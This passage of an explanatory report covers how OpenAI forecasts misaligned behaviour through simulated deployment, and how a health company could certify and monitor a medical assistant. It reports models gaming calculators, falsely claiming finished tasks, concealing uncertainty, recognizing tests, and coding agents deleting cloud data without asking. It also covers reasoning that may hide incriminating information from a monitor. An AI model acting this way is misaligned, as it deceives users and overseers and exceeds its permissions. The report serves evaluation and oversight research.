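| Forecasts of 6 March 2026, before release | 11 of 20 (0.64) | 7 of 9 (0.13) |
| Forecasts of 20 April, after release but before the team saw the outcomes | 12 of 20 (0.20) | 8 of 9 (0.006) |
| Analysis corrected after the team saw the outcomes | 11 of 20 (0.66) | 6 of 9 (0.047) |

The April forecasts came from a more realistic version of the simulation. The team later found two mistakes in the alternatives, a programming error in the estimates from difficult prompts and a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both errors had made the simulation look better than it was, and the team reported only the corrected analysis as its result. Williams and colleagues write that the final comparison with the difficult prompts should not count as confirmatory, even though its p-value is below 0.05. Only the 6 March forecasts were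 made before release, and they show no statistically significant advantage over either alternative.

### Errors from the environment and from the conversations

The forecast for GPT-5.4 could be wrong because users brought different conversations to it than to GPT-5.2, or because the simulation differed from the real product. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 answer messages from its own conversations after release. The error then splits into two factors:

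forecast / real rate = (simulated rate on old conversations / simulated rate on new conversations) × (simulated rate on new conversations / real rate)

The first factor compares two rates produced by the same model in the same simulation, so it measures the change in conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies to the same kind of conversation, so it measures the difference in environment, meaning the tools, settings and software around the model. If one factor is above 1 and the other is below 1, the errors partly cancel.

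Flaws in the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of eight in the calculator-hacking forecast. The researchers suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from the product's, which they say they have since fixed.

This gives the health company a reason to test the complete product, because a mistake in the setup can matter more than a mistake in the weights. But the small effect of the conversations may not carry over to other releases. People probably used GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 for much the same things, and Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't provide evidence about a model with substantially new abilities.

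Failure rates also varied from week to week while the model stayed the same. The median variation within one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next, although the largest changes came with new models. OpenAI adjusted its system prompts during these periods, which could explain some of the variation. Williams and colleagues had drawn messages from the whole previous deployment, and they suggest using only the most recent weeks instead.

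### Claiming that no new kind of failure appeared

The third registered hypothesis was that no new, untracked kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in GPT-5.4's ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 0.003% or more. An audit of the roughly 700,000 conversations after release found none.

To calculate the limit, the researchers assumed the audit finds every new kind of behaviour that occurs at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and a total error of 5%, which leaves 0.5% for each kind. The limit is the rate at which a behaviour would have only a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times, which is the Clopper–Pearson bound for nine occurrences. With 700,000 replies, the limit is 0.00286%, or an average of 20 occurrences in the sample.

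The limit then depends on how many occurrences the audit detects. If it detects half of them and needs ten detections to report a new kind, the limit doubles to 0.0057%. If it detects one in ten, the limit is 0.029%. The evidence that the audit works comes from a simulation of GPT-5.1's release, in which it would have found calculator hacking. The researchers already knew about calculator hacking by then, and they describe this as limited evidence from a single, fairly common behaviour.

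The claim is also an average over all conversations in the sample. If a new fault occurred only in a type of conversation that makes up one in 200, the same share as emergencies at the health company, it could affect 0.57% of those conversations and still stay below the limit. At the 18 billion messages a week that ChatGPT handled in July 2025, a rate just under the limit would mean about 500,000 failures a week, although the claim covers only part of that traffic.

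OpenAI puts the lowest failure rate the method can practically estimate at one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain no failures 37% of the time. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are more likely to go wrong, and they cite extreme-value forecasts as related work.

### Whether the model could recognize a simulation

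A forecast can fail if the model behaves better when it recognizes a test. Williams and colleagues checked GPT-5.2 for this in three ways. They asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 to read each complete conversation and classify it as real use or a test. They also searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test, and for any reasoning about oversight, such as how somebody might grade it.

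| Source | Classified as a test | Mentions an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.9% | 0% | 1.5% |

With two further capability tests included, the range for traditional tests in the first column was 98.9–100%. The classifier seems to have relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified as tests came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

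The similar rates for real and simulated conversations are good evidence that replaying messages avoids the usual signs of a test. They don't prove the model can't tell the two apart, because the classifier never had to choose between a real conversation and a simulated one. A model could also recognize a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Not all traditional tests are easy to recognize, either. OpenAI notes that many of its own come from real conversations and don't have this problem.

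### What outsiders can check

People outside OpenAI can read the registered forecasts but can't check them against the rates after release, because the conversations and outcomes are private. No independent replication appears to have been published.

Outside researchers can repeat part of the method with WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each write a new final reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations, then compared the failure rates with those in ChatGPT. The WildChat estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for estimates from recent ChatGPT conversations. They correctly predicted which of two models would fail less often 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

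Outsiders usually can't see a model's full reasoning either, which makes deception harder to grade. The companion post by Sheahan and Carroll gives different figures from the paper for this problem:

| Average error on misaligned behaviour | Grader sees the reasoning | Grader does not |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 2.5 times | 3.1 times |
| Companion post | 3.6 times | 4.0 times |

Sheahan and Carroll attribute such differences to the post covering five models and the paper only three. In the paper, the difference between the two columns was not statistically significant, but an average can hide large effects on individual behaviours. For concealed uncertainty, where the model presents a doubtful answer as certain, the error roughly tripled when the grader could not see the reasoning.

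WildChat was a much poorer guide to failures in agentic work, where a model uses tools and carries out multi-step tasks. Sheahan and Carroll put six of their 19 categories in this group, including calculator hacking and false claims to have finished a task. They report that errors on these six were about 37 times as large as on the rest. They must have calculated this differently from the averages in the table. The six make up most of the eight misaligned behaviours in the post, and an error can't be smaller than a factor of one, so errors 37 times as large would have pushed the average far above 3.6. The weakness is still plausible, because WildChat contains few agentic conversations.

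Sheahan and Carroll also ran 15 models from four companies on 10,000 WildChat prompts and had GPT-5.4 judge the replies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an auditing tool developed by Anthropic, and for these the WildChat and Petri rankings agreed almost perfectly. The rankings are therefore consistent, but nobody can check whether the failure rates are right without the other companies' deployment data. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models, although using another OpenAI model as the judge produced almost the same order.

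### Later system cards

OpenAI has since used the method for several releases and reported the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI had the model answer messages from recent GPT-5.4 conversations and estimated how often it would produce disallowed content. In the card for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI said that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 estimates with the real rates because the simulation had changed too much. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping its old measuring procedure and running it alongside the new one.

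In the same card, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would conceal uncertainty in ChatGPT about 10% less often than GPT-5.5, and misrepresent its work about 30% less often. OpenAI treated a change as significant if its p-value was below 0.1 and did not correct for testing several behaviours. At that threshold, about one in ten unchanged behaviours can appear to have changed.

The forecast for coding agents was less favourable, as simulated deployment suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol would more often take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* noted that many of the card's observations about the model's overreach came from such simulations. OpenAI reports that it found increases of similar size when it monitored employees' real use of the model. This supports the forecast,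 though OpenAI made both measurements on its own private data.

Coding agents are hard to simulate because their tools can change files and contact other systems. A new model with access to the real tools could cause the damage the forecast is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another language model write the tools' responses, using the original conversation, a copy of the code, records of past responses and read-only access to network services. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions. A judge model was shown a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. This error rate was lower in later system cards, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and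 42.6% for its successor, GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same 54,218 internal coding tasks. An automated monitor flagged 34 severe actions by Astra (0.063%) and 73 by Sol (0.135%). The difference is too large to be chance if the tasks are independent, but the comparison still calls for caution.

Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. The rate was 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from several models. When OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This exclusion would miss any tasks in which a model recognized the simulation but didn't mention it in its reasoning.

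The monitor may also be less able to detect Astra's failures. It relies on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely to contain incriminating information. If the monitor's detection rate for Astra's severe actions were less than about 47% of its rate for Sol's, the apparent improvement would disappear. To rule this out, OpenAI would need to estimate both detection rates on tasks like these.

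### Monitoring the health assistant after release

The health company's certificate covers six months, and its assumptions could fail at any time in that period. Suppose the released assistant handles 100,000 conversations a week, of which about 500 are emergencies. For each conversation, the company should log:

- the date and the versions of the model, its instructions and its safeguards
- the case type, with the version of the classifier that assigned it
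- how the message arrived, for example typed, dictated or with an attached file
- for graded conversations, the chance of selection, the grade and the grader

It should also count the conversations that nobody may read, because a growing number would make the rest less representative.

Each week, clinicians could grade 100 randomly chosen emergencies, at most one per user, and smaller samples of the other types. Some of the emergencies should again come from a small random sample of unflagged conversations. The company should register its forecasts before it looks at these grades, so that it can't adjust the forecasts to match.

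The company can recompute the weights every week from the latest deployment mix, because this requires no new grades. With the failure rates from the oversampled test, the upper bound on the average failure rate would stay below 3% until difficult conversations rose from 9.5% to about 13% of the total. Beyond that, the company would need more tests or a weaker claim.

The recorded mix of conversations can change even if the users haven't. The classifier flagged 0.9% of conversations in the pilot. If it began to flag 1.3%, emergencies might have doubled to 1% of conversations, or the classifier's specificity might have fallen from 99.5% to 99.1%. Reading a sample of flagged conversations would show which had happened, because about 62% would be real emergencies in the first case and 31% in the second. The company should recompute the weights only if the users have changed. Otherwise, it should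 correct the classifier's count.

**What withdraws the certificate.** Under its own terms, the certificate ends when the company changes the assistant's version, instructions or safeguards. The company can replay its stored emergencies with the new version before releasing it, but it needs new grades and a new certificate. It should also withdraw the claim that fewer than 1% of emergencies go wrong in any of these cases:

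- Clinicians find two or more failures among the 100 emergencies in one week.
- More than 0.4% of emergencies, or about two a week, are of a kind that the pilot did not cover.
- A second reading suggests that clinicians catch fewer than about 60% of unsafe replies.

The second and third limits follow from the 0.6% bound on failures in the pilot's 500 emergencies. The first is a compromise between detecting failures quickly and not withdrawing the certificate wrongly. If the assistant failed in 5% of emergencies, the rule would have a 96% chance of detecting it in the first week. If it failed in 0.1%, the rule would wrongly withdraw the certificate about 11% of the time over six months. At a failure rate of 1%, the chance of detection is 26% in any one week and 71% within four weeks.

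After seven weeks, the company would have at least 628 graded emergencies from real use. It could then issue a new 1% certificate if no more than two of the first 628 were graded as failures, provided it had set that rule in advance. This certificate would hold even if the pilot's users differed from the released product's users, but only if later emergencies resembled those of the first seven weeks.

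Companies can also monitor every conversation automatically, as OpenAI does for Astra whenever the model uses tools. The monitor can catch failures that a weekly sample misses, but companies need to correct its count for missed failures and false alarms, as they would for any other grader. One confirmed user report of serious harm is also a good reason to suspend the certificate while clinicians look for similar conversations.
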